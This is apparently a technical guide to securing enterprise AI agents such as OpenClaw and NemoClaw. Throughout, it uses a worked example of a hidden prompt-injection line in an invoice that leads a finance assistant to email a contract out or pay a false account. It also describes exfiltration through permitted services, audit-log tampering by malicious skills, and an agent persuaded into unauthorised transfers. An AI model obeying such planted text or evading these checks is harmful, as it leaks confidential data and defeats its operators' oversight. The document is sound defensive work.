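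Suppose the invoice links to a delivery note on a courier's website that is not on the list. When the assistant requests the page, OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt. A monitoring screen shows the operator the host, the port and the program that made the request, sometimes with the method and path. The operator can approve or reject the request. If the operator approves it, OpenShell adds the host to the running policy and the assistant can try again.

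The operator has to decide with little information, since the screen shows where the request was going but not why or what data it carried. It is also easy to approve requests carelessly because a single key followed by a confirmation approves every pending request at once, as NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* explains.

NVIDIA describes approvals as applying to the "current session", but an approved host stays on the list when the sandbox restarts, and NemoClaw's rebuild and clone commands carry it forward. To remove it, the administrator can edit the policy or destroy the sandbox and set up a new one.

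OpenClaw has its own, weaker allowlist for companies that run commands on the gateway's machine. The developers added it as an option in August 2026 and say it covers "cooperating traffic only". A cooperating program sends its traffic through OpenClaw's proxy, which checks the destination. A program that opens a raw connection bypasses that proxy, and only the company's own firewall or proxy can stop it. The allowlist therefore offers little protection against a malicious skill running outside a sandbox.

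### When the contract leaves through a permitted service

Even if the administrator has got everything right, the assistant might follow the hidden line in the invoice and email the contract to an outside address. Its request to the company's mail server would use the same host, port, program, method and path as a normal reply to the supplier. Only the recipient and the attachment would differ, and both are in the body of the request. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests check the method, the path and any parameters in the address, but not the body.

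The same gap exists for agents that call tools on other servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenShell can permit a tool by name but cannot yet restrict its arguments, so an agent allowed to use a "send email" tool can email anyone.

Allowing access to chat services and code hosts is no safer. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that the Slack preset lets an agent post to any channel its access token covers, and that the GitHub preset lets it write to repositories. Even the Balanced tier may let data out, because it passes traffic to npm without inspecting the requests. An attacker who put their own npm key in the hidden line could presumably have the assistant publish the contract as a package. NVIDIA's preset for PyPI, Python's equivalent of npm, blocks publishing.

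A read-only rule doesn't stop information from leaving either. A request to fetch a page can carry the contract price in the page's address, where whoever runs the website can read it. NVIDIA points out that, for some connections, a rule with a wildcard in the host name lets the agent look up any matching name, which can itself contain stolen data.

NVIDIA acknowledges that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path". According to Adversa AI's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks*, people have demonstrated such leaks through channels that NemoClaw's policy approves. Adversa makes SecureClaw, a security tool for OpenClaw, so it has an interest in finding fault with NemoClaw, but it agrees with NVIDIA on this point.

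A company can also add a check on content. NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* describes programs that inspect traffic after the network policy has permitted it and then pass, change or block it. The company could write one that blocks any outgoing email to an address missing from its register of suppliers. This would stop the attack in the invoice, but the assistant could still send one supplier's contract to a rival supplier, since both are in the register. A search for confidential phrases would catch some of those messages, but the model might paraphrase, translate or encode the text in a way the search doesn't recognise.

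Limits on destinations and documents don't account for where the contents came from or who asked for them to be sent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one malicious email. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker.

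This attack needs private data, untrusted text and an outward channel. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted text the attacker can't give the agent instructions, and without an outward channel the agent may obey but can't send the data out. The finance assistant has all three whenever it reads an invoice, checks it against a contract and writes to the supplier. The company can't remove any of them, but it can control how the assistant combines them.

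### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data and uses the label to restrict where the data may go. The idea dates from the 1970s. In an agent, ordinary code outside the model tracks the labels and checks them before each tool call.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can simply be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives something new from two sources, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either source was, and only people who may read both sources may read it:

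readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2).

Suppose a contract is trusted, and only the accounts department, the legal department and supplier A may read it. An invoice is untrusted, and only the accounts department and supplier A may read it. If the assistant drafts an email based on both, the draft is untrusted, and only the accounts department and supplier A may read it.

Two rules then cover most tool calls. The trusted-action rule permits a call only if the model decided on it before any untrusted text had entered its context. The permitted-flow rule concerns calls that send data out, and requires that every recipient may read the data:

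recipients ⊆ readers(data).

A tool call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. The draft reply to supplier A satisfies the second, so it can go out even though the model has read an untrusted invoice. An email that sends the contract to the attacker's address fails both. So does an email that sends supplier B's contract to supplier A, which the list of destinations and the register of suppliers would both have allowed. If an employee asks the assistant to send the contract to a new outside lawyer, and the assistant has read nothing untrusted, the first rule permits the email.

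The trusted-action rule can apply to a payment's arguments as well. An account number copied from the invoice is untrusted, so the system blocks the payment or asks a person. The assistant would have to take the number from the company's own register. This is inconvenient when a supplier really has changed banks, but a person should check that case anyway.

All of this depends on correct labels, which somebody has to supply. If the company labels the contract as readable by everyone, the permitted-flow rule will let the agent send it to anyone. Existing access rights on shared folders might be a reasonable starting point for the labels.

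A harder problem is that the labels get stricter as the agent works. Once the invoice is in the message list, everything the model produces afterwards counts as untrusted, because any part of the list may have influenced it. An agent that follows the trusted-action rule can then take almost no consequential action without asking. CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, avoid this by keeping the untrusted text out of the list.

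### How CaMeL and Fides hide the invoice

Both systems build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. One model, the planner, decides which tools to call and never receives untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, the system stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The second, quarantined model can read the contents and answer questions about them, but has no tools.

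Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed CaMeL, in which the planner works out the steps from the employee's request alone. For "check this invoice against the contract and prepare the payment", it might plan to open the attachment, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, fetch the delivery date and contract price, compare them, and call the payment tool. The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model and could make it return a false account number, but it cannot add a step that emails the contract, because the plan already exists. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool uses it, so it can stop the payment tool from using the false account number.

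This design limits flexibility because, as Kolluri and colleagues put it, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on the results that tools return along the way. If the employee says "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", the planner cannot set out the steps, because they depend on what the email says.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed Fides to be less rigid. It hides only data that would change the label of the planner's context, so an entry from a trusted calendar stays visible. When the planner needs the contents of a hidden variable, it can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves an attacker no room to pass on an instruction. It can also open the variable and read everything, but this makes its context untrusted, so the rules restrict what it may do. A yes-or-no answer can still be wrong, because the hidden text could cause the quarantined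 model to answer that the invoice matches the contract when it doesn't.

Costa and colleagues formally define the difference between easy and hard tasks. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it regardless of the data. Forwarding today's invoices to a colleague is nearly data-independent, because the planner can pass on the variables without reading their contents. A task is data-dependent if different data require different actions, as when the assistant has to complete the items on a to-do list. Planners that hide data work well on data-independent tasks but poorly on data-dependent ones.

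The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in the set. When they switched off the policy checks, practical attacks got through every planner, including Fides, so the protection depends on the checks, not just on hiding the text.

The figures on usefulness depend on the comparison. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3%. A company deciding whether to adopt such a system will care more about how it compares with an unprotected agent. On that comparison, Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, report that CaMeL, Fides and similar designs reduced task completion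 on AgentDojo by up to 30%. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and the larger gain with o1 suggests that better models cope better with hidden data, so the loss may be smaller today.

Neither system is a complete defence. Both assume that the tools work as intended, so neither protects against a malicious skill. A model that reads only trusted text can also still make mistakes.

### Prudentia and other successors

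Kolluri and colleagues argue that the 30% figure is unfair to information-flow control. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected one that, in effect, had someone approving everything it did. A company that lets an agent send payments would want a person to approve many of its actions, with or without label tracking. The labels should therefore be judged by how many of those approvals they make unnecessary.

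Two proposed measures track how much an agent relies on human intervention. The first is the total number of interventions across the tasks the agent completes. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks it completes with no more than k interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking reduced the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

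Prudentia, the successor to Fides, shows the planner the rules that apply and the labels on its data so that it can avoid violations. Before opening a variable, the planner has to justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make next. Prudentia enforces the rules the same way Fides does. Without human intervention, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than Fides, and it reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no interventions on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, but every task there was data-independent.

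Prudentia asks for fewer approvals partly because it introduces a new kind of request. It can ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks that each need a sensitive tool, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

Endorsement is risky for the finance assistant because an employee who endorses the invoice would be vouching for a line of white text that nobody can see, and the assistant could then act on it as a trusted instruction. Kolluri and colleagues measured interventions on harmless tasks and assumed that the person would say yes, so their results show how much time endorsement saves but not how often people would endorse an attack. A company that uses endorsement should at least show the employee the plain text that the model will receive. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for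 releasing confidential data because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

Other projects try to track influence more precisely, so that one invoice doesn't make everything after it untrusted. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint follows untrusted influence through both the model and the ordinary code around it, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Reliable tracking is difficult because code can match an account number that the model copied exactly, but has no text to match when the invoice only influenced a decision. Work in this area continued through the autumn with *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), on privacy leaks from agents, and *PACE* (2026), which bases an agent's tool permissions on the origin of its data.

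### The intent-to-execution analysis of NemoClaw

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) addresses what all these defences should guarantee. It compares an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent when it turns a request into operations.

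They divide this into four properties and use these to judge eleven defences, including NemoClaw and CaMeL. The examples in the table show how the properties apply to the invoice.

| Property | Requirement | A violation | NemoClaw | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action stems from an authenticated user's instruction | The hidden line makes the assistant email the contract | None | Full |
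| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data goes only to authorised destinations | Supplier B's prices end up in a reply to supplier A | None | Full |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text does not change a decision | A boastful cover letter makes the assistant accept a higher price | None | None |
| Tool integrity | Each component does only what it declares | A scanning skill uploads the contract | Partial | None |

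Judgment integrity is the least familiar of these. Let q be the user's request, d the document the agent has to read and δ some added text that has no bearing on the right answer. The agent's decision J should then satisfy

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

meaning that the added text makes no difference. CaMeL cannot guarantee this, because the cover letter contains no instruction and causes no forbidden tool call. Qu and colleagues consider it the hardest property to enforce, since the agent has to read the document in order to judge it.

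Qu and colleagues conclude that NemoClaw limits what a malicious component can reach but does not separate instructions from data or track information across tool calls. Their rating of "None" for data flow is a little harsh, since NemoClaw does stop data from going to unlisted hosts, and they give another system, Progent, credit for policies that restrict the arguments of tool calls. But they are right about the case that matters here, because once NemoClaw permits the mail server, it keeps no record of which earlier tool call supplied the attachment. They assessed the published designs and did not attack any of the systems.

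NVIDIA comes closest to addressing this with its middleware, which can read the email as it goes out. That might earn NemoClaw a partial mark, but the middleware only checks traffic and does not follow the contract from the file to the email. Qu and colleagues also respond to the objection that no practical system could satisfy all four properties. They reply that the properties are a target, much as formal verification sets a standard of correctness that most software doesn't meet. That is reasonable, but tracking data flow still requires someone to write a policy for each tool, which they admit is impractical for large numbers of third-party skills.

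Their definition also has a gap, because it counts only failures caused by attacks. An assistant that reads "4.800,00" as 4.80 euros would satisfy all four properties and still pay the wrong amount.

CaMeL and NemoClaw have different strengths, and a company would want both a planner that tracks labels and a sandbox around the skills. OpenClaw already has a limited form of label tracking. When a tool brings in text from the network, OpenClaw marks everything the model writes for the rest of that turn as tainted. According to its documentation, the mark controls what may enter the agent's lasting memory, but not what the agent may email. The mark also applies only to text from network tools, so if another program saves the invoice to a folder and the assistant opens it later, OpenClaw does not mark the turn.

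## Credentials, identity and records

The egress policy lets the finance assistant reach the company's mail server, but the server only answers requests with a valid credential. That credential determines whose mailbox the assistant can open and what it can do there, and it often allows far more than the assistant's job requires.

### Tokens, scopes and saved logins

The cleanest way to give an assistant access to a mailbox, calendar or file store is a delegated token. When an employee connects the assistant to Google, for example, Google shows the permissions it requests. If the employee agrees, Google gives the assistant an access token, which normally works for an hour, and a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking again. The assistant never learns the employee's password, but it can keep renewing its access until somebody revokes it. Most large office services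 use this procedure, which follows a standard called OAuth.

Each token has a scope, the set of operations that it permits. The service defines the scopes, and a company can only pick from what is there. These are the main ones for Google Calendar and for Google's file store, Drive:

| Scope | What a program with this token can do |
|---|---|
| calendar.freebusy | See when the employee is busy |
| calendar.events.readonly | Read the events in all the employee's calendars |
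| calendar.events | Read, create, change and delete events in all of them |
| drive.file | Read, change and delete files that the employee picked for the program or that the program created |
| drive.readonly | Read every file the employee can open |
| drive | Read, change and delete every file the employee can |

The finance assistant only has to look up deliveries in one calendar, but Google Calendar has no scope for reading a single existing calendar. The narrowest scope that shows what an event is about also lets the assistant read the employee's medical appointments. To move a delivery, the assistant needs a token that can delete every event in every calendar. The same token lets it invite an outsider to a new event, and Google will email the invitation with whatever text the assistant put in it.

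Drive is a little better, because the "drive.file" scope lets the employee pick just one supplier's contract. But that scope has no read-only version, so the assistant can share the contract with an outside address if the employee has the right to do so. The "drive.readonly" scope prevents sharing but lets the assistant read the whole archive of thousands of contracts.

OpenClaw can watch a mailbox over IMAP, an old protocol for fetching mail, but a Gmail token for IMAP has to grant full access to the mailbox, including permanent deletion. OpenClaw partly compensates by passing each incoming message to an isolated session with restricted tools, so a session that reads an invoice with a hidden instruction can't use most of the access the token grants.

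An API key is a long string that a service gives to a customer's program. Many keys never expire, and many don't name a person. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) warns that agents often keep these keys in ordinary settings files, where any program running under the same account can read them. The company sells identity security, so it has a reason to emphasize the risk, but it sensibly advises giving the agent short-lived credentials for one task wherever the service offers them.

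A saved browser login has no scope. When an employee signs in to a supplier's website, the site leaves a cookie in the browser and then treats whoever controls that browser as the employee. An agent that drives the browser can do anything the employee could do there, including changing the account's settings. Some browser agents let a person or a password manager fill in the password so that the model never receives it, but the agent still works inside the signed-in session afterwards.

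### Credential brokering, step by step

Credential brokering keeps the real key away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder string that is useless by itself. Trusted code at the edge of the network replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in requests to listed hosts.

OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes one version in detail. Suppose the finance assistant checks deliveries with a courier's tracking service, which has given the company an API key.

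1. An administrator saves the key in the gateway's store as a protected secret. After that, neither the agent nor the settings page can display it.
2. The administrator binds the key to an exact host name, such as api.courier.example. OpenClaw accepts no wildcards, and it never sends out a key that has no host.
3. The assistant runs a command to look up the parcel. OpenClaw starts the command with the placeholder where the key would normally be, and gives it a one-off password for a proxy on the same machine.
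4. The command sends its request to the proxy, placeholder included. The proxy can read this encrypted request because OpenClaw has set up the command to trust the proxy's certificate.
5. The proxy checks the password, then looks up which key the placeholder stands for and which hosts may receive it. If the request is going anywhere else, the proxy refuses it without decrypting the key.
6. If the host matches, the proxy inserts the real key, encrypts the request again and sends it to the courier. The reply goes back to the command.
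7. When the command ends, OpenClaw cancels the password and closes the command's connections.

The placeholder is an encrypted copy of the key that only the running gateway can decrypt, so an attacker who tricks the assistant into emailing the placeholder gets nothing usable. If the courier's server redirects the request to another host, the proxy checks the new destination separately.

The assistant can also request a key it doesn't have. It names the key and gives a reason, an employee types the value into a masked field, and the gateway saves it directly to the store. The value never enters the chat or the message list. The model writes the reason, so an attacker who deceives the assistant could get it to give a convincing reason for requesting a key that the attacker wants it to have.

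When the proxy refuses a request, its error message includes the command that would add the refused host to the key's list. This helps when a courier has changed its address, but an administrator in a hurry could paste in the command and expose the key to an attacker's server.

Other projects, including OpenShell, use the same pattern. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, injects credentials outside the sandbox and warns customers to choose trusted hosts because those hosts receive the real credential. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes the setup in Hermes, its open-source agent, where the sandbox holds meaningless tokens and a proxy on the host machine replaces them with real credentials.

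OpenClaw's version of brokering is off by default and mainly serves commands that run on the gateway's own machine. Commands in a sandbox get neither the placeholders nor the proxy, so an administrator who moves them there, as most security advice recommends, loses this form of brokering. Certain jobs on rented cloud machines are an exception. Keeping the commands on the gateway's machine leaves them next to the store, which is an ordinary database file with restrictive file permissions. OpenClaw's developers say the store doesn't stop an agent running there from reading files. A company that wants both a sandbox and brokering is better off with OpenShell, which was built to combine them.

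### Whether a compromised agent has anything left to steal

OpenClaw's documentation for corporate buyers claims that a "fully compromised agent context holds nothing worth exfiltrating". This is roughly true of the courier's key but false of the context as a whole, because the message list contains the contract, the invoice and the calendar entry. The attacker in the invoice example wanted the contract and never asked for a key.

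The agent also doesn't need to see a key to use it. If the administrator has bound a mail credential to the company's mail server, the proxy inserts that credential in any request to the server, including one that sends the contract to a stranger. The proxy does the same for a payment request to a permitted bank.

OpenClaw's *Secrets*, which seems to be the later text, is more careful. It says that brokering does not "protect other private context or prevent misuse of an authorized service", and that a permitted service can send a credential back to the agent. Some services do this routinely. Suppose a calendar script renews its own access and holds a placeholder for Google's refresh token. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token on the way to Google, and Google would reply with a new access token that the script, and so the agent, could read. That token would work from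 any computer for the next hour. To avoid this, trusted code outside the agent has to handle the renewal.

A deceived agent may be able to give an attacker access that outlasts its own. If its token permits changes to mail settings, it can create a rule that forwards every new message to the attacker, and the rule will keep working after the administrator shuts the agent down. Some services also let anyone with one key create more.

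Brokering is still worth having, though its developers claim too much for it. If an agent holds a key directly, an attacker who copies it can use it a month later from another country, and the company will see nothing unusual on its own machines. When the key is brokered, the attacker normally has to keep working through the agent, at the agent's pace and under its egress policy, and loses access when the company stops the agent. Brokering also keeps keys out of chat transcripts and memory files, where they might otherwise stay for years.

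### Acting as the employee or under its own name

A personal assistant usually acts as the employee who owns it. It uses their tokens, has access to their files and sends mail under their name. This is quick to set up and may be enough for one person's calendar.

How easily the company can stop an agent depends on the credential the agent uses. If the agent holds a delegated token, an administrator can revoke the token without changing the employee's password. If it uses the employee's browser login, the administrator has to end the employee's sessions and perhaps change the password during the working day. When an administrator revokes a credential in OpenClaw's store, a command that is already running keeps its original copy of the permissions until it exits, so the administrator also has to stop the command or revoke the key at the service.

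The damage to accountability is greater. If the contract goes out from the employee's mailbox, the mail server logs the employee as the sender. The log may also show that a connected program sent the message, but if the agent uses a browser login, there is often nothing to distinguish its clicks from the employee's. The company then can't easily tell whether an employee who blames the agent is telling the truth.

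The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, such as a separate mailbox and user account. An administrator can then suspend the agent's account without locking anyone else out, and every service logs the agent's actions under the agent's name. For shared chats, Auth0, which sells sign-in software, similarly recommends a limited "work bot" with its own credentials and no access to anyone's personal accounts, files or memory.

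A separate account also gets around the coarse scopes. Users can share a single Drive folder or Google calendar with another account as read-only. If the company shares only supplier A's contract with the finance assistant's account, even a token with the broad "drive.readonly" scope can read only that contract. The assistant can't see the employee's medical appointments because nobody shared them with its account. This is probably the best reason to pay for an extra account, and it works today with sharing settings that office staff already know.

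Giving an agent its own account is a weak control when several people can instruct it. Suppose the assistant's account can open the payroll folder because the head of accounts needs it to. A junior clerk who can't open that folder can ask the assistant what a colleague earns. The service treats the request as legitimate because it comes from the assistant's account, and nothing in the request identifies the clerk. The log also records only the assistant, so it is little help in tracing who asked.

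A good record would name both the agent and the employee it acts for. Palo Alto Networks calls this authenticated delegation and recommends it over impersonation, with the employee separately confirming high-risk actions. OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another that can name the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. The receiving service still has to check and log both names.

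Red Hat is building identity and credential controls for agents into its enterprise platform. Red Hat (2026) argues that agents "need identity, not just authentication", meaning that a valid key grants access without showing which agent is using it. Fernandes, who runs Red Hat's AI business unit, says each agent on the platform carries a cryptographic workload identity, a signed proof of which running program is making a request. Red Hat's MCP Gateway, which the company describes as a developer preview, uses this identity to decide which tools to show the agent. It also exchanges the agent's token for one with narrower permissions for each service.

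If a hidden instruction in an invoice causes a finance assistant to send a contract, a workload identity can prove that the assistant sent it, and a delegation record can prove which employee it was working for at the time. Neither identifies the attacker who wrote the instruction, because the attacker has no account.

### Why separate tenants need separate gateways

OpenClaw's rule is that one gateway is one trust domain, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, according to its *Security trust model*. If the agent can read salary records, a clerk who can message it could use that access to find out a colleague's salary. An instruction such as "discuss salaries only with the head of accounts" doesn't remove the clerk's access, since only the model applies it.

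Giving the personnel department its own agent on the same gateway doesn't solve the problem either. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. The clerk could ask the finance assistant what the personnel officer discussed with the personnel agent that morning, and an attacker could do the same with another hidden line in an invoice. An administrator can restrict an agent to its own sessions, and sandboxed agents already see fewer sessions. But agents outside the sandbox can still read a sandboxed agent's transcripts unless the administrator restricts those agents too.

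OpenClaw has roles for people who share a gateway. Roles can limit which agents a person may use, whether that person sees other people's sessions, and which of eight operator scopes (read, write, admin and some narrower ones) the person's connection can have. The developers call them "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". The guide for corporate buyers says that a person without a role can do nothing, but OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* says that the person gets a default role, which the administrator should set to deny everything. If the administrator never configures roles, none of these limits apply.

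The developers therefore close many reports of one user reaching another user's data on a shared gateway without treating them as vulnerabilities. They state this policy openly, and it is defensible for a program that began as one person's assistant. A company must therefore run a separate gateway for each tenant, meaning each department or customer whose files the others must not see. OpenClaw's experimental "fleet" command creates the separate containers for this. For tenants who might attack each other, the documentation describes stronger barriers, up to separate machines.

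Separate gateways give little protection if they share a credential. If the accounts and personnel gateways both hold a token for the same mailbox, each can read the other's mail. Credentials are also easily shared within a gateway, because the secrets that OpenClaw's brokering protects belong to the whole team, and it can't yet reserve one for a particular person.

Some organisations have built the separation between users themselves. The United Nations University wrapped OpenClaw in a platform that gives each user an isolated workspace in a hardened container. The platform's developers also wrote a sign-in system that accepts Google, Microsoft and company accounts, explaining that OpenClaw "has no authentication". OpenClaw now authenticates devices and can take a verified identity from a company's sign-in service, but authentication alone doesn't separate one user's data from another's.

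OpenClaw Enterprise moves the job of separating trusted and untrusted workloads into the platform. Lin promises hard boundaries between the two. Goodtech, a French technology site, reported after Lin's announcement that the separation covers both workspaces and execution environments.

An earlier design proposal would give each tenant a namespace, a fenced-off area of the company's computing cluster with its own gateway, according to ClawBeat's news digest *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026). A shared controller would control who may deploy which agent. The design keeps the rule of one gateway per trust domain but automates creating and managing the gateways.

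The same proposal separates an agent's identity from that of the person who deploys it. An administrator with wide powers could then set up the finance assistant without passing those powers on, and the assistant would keep working after the administrator left the company. However, the shared controller would become a very attractive target, because anyone who took it over could presumably deploy an agent for any tenant. OCE's released code may differ from the proposal.

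### What an audit record can prove

An audit record shows who did what, when, with what authority and with what result, so that someone else can check it later. A company that uses an agent needs these records to investigate mistakes and to show customers or regulators that its controls were working.

OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes the ledger that the gateway keeps. The ledger records which agent ran, what triggered the run, the order in which the agent used its tools and how each step ended. It never stores prompts, messages, tool arguments, results, file names, web addresses or command output. By default, it includes entries about runs and tools but not entries about messages.

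Suppose the assistant has followed the hidden line and emailed the contract. The ledger would show that it started a run, used some tools and finished without an error, but not which file it sent or to whom. Turning on message records might not help. OpenClaw sends email through skills, and a message that bypasses its shared delivery system can leave no message record, so the theft could look the same in the records as a polite reply to the supplier.

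Leaving the contents out of the ledger is sensible, because recording every argument and result would create a second copy of the company's contracts and mail for an attacker to find. An investigator can still find the text in the conversation transcripts on the gateway and in the mail server's records, and match these to the ledger by time. If the agent has its own account, the mail server's log also shows directly which messages it sent.

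OpenClaw can also record who or what started each run and which permissions applied, but this feature is off by default. If employees connect with a shared password, OpenClaw marks the run as unattributed. If it recognises a device, it records the device but not a person. A company that wants names in its records therefore has to give people individual sign-ins before an incident.

The ledger keeps entries for 30 days and holds at most 100,000. An invoice that takes one run and four tool calls produces ten entries, since OpenClaw records the start and end of each. The ledger has room for about 10,000 such invoices, or 333 a day, and a department that processes more would lose records before 30 days.

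A 30-day retention period is too short for many frauds. Suppose the assistant reads the forged invoice on 1 March and saves the new account number, and the company pays on the due date, 31 March. The real supplier notices in the second week of April that no money has arrived. By then OpenClaw has deleted the entries from 1 March, the day the attack succeeded.

The ledger may have gaps even within the 30 days. OpenClaw writes entries through a queue to avoid slowing the agent down, and it can lose some if the queue fills up or the gateway crashes. The developers warn that "absence of a row proves nothing" and advise companies that need a complete archive to send the data to an external system.

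An external system also keeps the records where the agent can't change them. OpenClaw's ledger is part of the gateway's database, on the same machine where a default installation runs the agent's commands. A malicious skill that can write to that database could finish an attack by deleting the entries about itself. Running commands in a sandbox can block the skill's direct access to the database, but anyone who takes over the gateway can still alter the records. Each record should be copied off the machine as soon as OpenClaw creates it, to an add-only store like Airlock's external ledger.

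The agent's credentials matter here as much as its file access. An assistant with full rights to its mailbox can delete an incriminating message from the sent folder, but the mail server's log will still have an entry for it. The assistant can delete that entry only if someone has also given it administrator rights, which no finance assistant needs.

According to Goodtech, OCE goes further than the ledger in each gateway by keeping a complete and unalterable log of every tool call, decision and outside interaction. Whether the log is unalterable depends on who administers the storage, so a buyer should ask whether the people and programs that run the agents can delete it. Fernandes describes an even fuller record on Red Hat's platform, which captures every prompt, tool call and reasoning step. That would let an investigator find the hidden line and see when the assistant read it. It would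 also put contracts and salaries in the log, so the company would have to guard the log at least as closely as the original files.

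## Rules and approvals before an action, with calendars as the test case

An audit record can show that the assistant emailed the contract, but only after the contract has gone. Pre-action authorization is a check by ordinary code, before a tool runs, of whether the company's rules allow this action with these details. It works as a function:

decision = authorize(who, tool, details, context)

Here "who" means the agent and the employee it works for. The tool is whatever the model requested, such as "create event", and the details are its arguments, such as the date, description and guests. The context is anything else the rules depend on, such as how many events the agent has already deleted today. The decision is allow, deny or ask.

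If the decision is "ask", the action waits for an approval, a decision on that one proposed action by someone other than the agent. An administrator writes an authorization rule in advance and code applies it the same way to every call, whereas an approver judges each call as it comes up and may decide similar calls differently at different times of day.

A company could instead put a rule such as "Never invite outsiders without asking" in the prompt. The model will usually follow it, but later text can override it, as with any other warning in the prompt. A line hidden in an invitation can change which call the model produces, but authorization code still applies the same rules to that call.

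### Tool names and side effects

The simplest rules block tools only by name, so an agent without its file-writing tool can still write files through the shell. In read-only sessions, OpenClaw therefore withholds the file-changing tools from the model and also refuses shell commands.

Rules on a call's details are more precise. They work better for a guest list, which code can compare with a list of permitted addresses, than for a shell command, which is itself a small program. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an administrator can list the programs an agent may run and add a pattern for their arguments, so that "python3" may run "safe.py" and no other script. But if the list also has an entry for "python3" without a pattern, the agent can run any Python script.

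Users often write rules as broad as that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

Even a careful list of trusted commands can match the wrong program. *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes how OpenClaw on Macs could treat a file named "echo" in the agent's folder as the trusted system command of that name and run the file without approval. The developers planned the fix for version 2026.2.22, and their later documentation describes stricter matching.

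A calendar rule that denies "create event" still leaves "update event" available, which can add a guest or rewrite a description that existing guests will see. The administrator has to start from the effects the company wants to prevent, then find every tool that can cause them, including the shell and the browser.

### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for checks of this kind. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A policy pack adds the rules for one kind of action, such as sending a message. Before each tool call, the program that runs the agent passes the call to OAP and waits while OAP goes through these steps:

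1. It denies the call if the passport has expired or an administrator has suspended it.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list this kind of action, or if no policy pack covers it.
3. It denies the call if the proof of identity behind the passport is too weak for this kind of action.
4. It tests each rule in the pack and denies the call if the call breaks one, for instance because the recipient is not on a list.
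5. If the passport requires approval, it returns "escalate", which corresponds to "ask".
6. Otherwise it allows the call.

OAP signs a record of every decision. Its rules contain only comparisons and list look-ups, with no language model involved, so the same inputs always give the same result. If the service is down, OAP denies the action, so an outage stops the agent instead of leaving it unchecked.

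These rules and approvals work only if the agent program checks them before it acts. OAP relies on a hook in OpenClaw, a point in the code where a plugin can step in before every tool call. Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker who controls the agent program can skip the hook.

The check would add less than a second in total to the finance assistant's four tool calls per invoice. Across 1,000 requests to the vendor's cloud service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds because of the way the program starts.

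The evidence on security comes from a public game in which players tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Players succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts at the easiest level, where the policy permitted nearly everything, and in none of 879 attempts at the hardest level, which offered a $5,000 prize.

That contrast is less impressive than it looks because the agent at the hardest level had no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it could not have made a transfer for an honest customer either. Removing the transfer tool would have had the same effect. The game does show that players could not get past the code even when they had persuaded the model, but it doesn't show that rules can separate good transfers from bad ones, which is what a company needs them to do.

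The easiest level is more informative. The model declined to try a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the code stopped only five more. The model's own judgment was therefore nearly the whole defence, and it failed about three times out of four. However, the players chose their own levels, and most of them relied more on persuasion than on technical attacks. Uchibeke, who discloses the connection in the paper, founded APort Technologies, which develops OAP's reference version and runs the game. The reference version did not yet include the "escalate" step, so a company that wanted a person to decide had to build that step itself.

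### Progent's changing permissions

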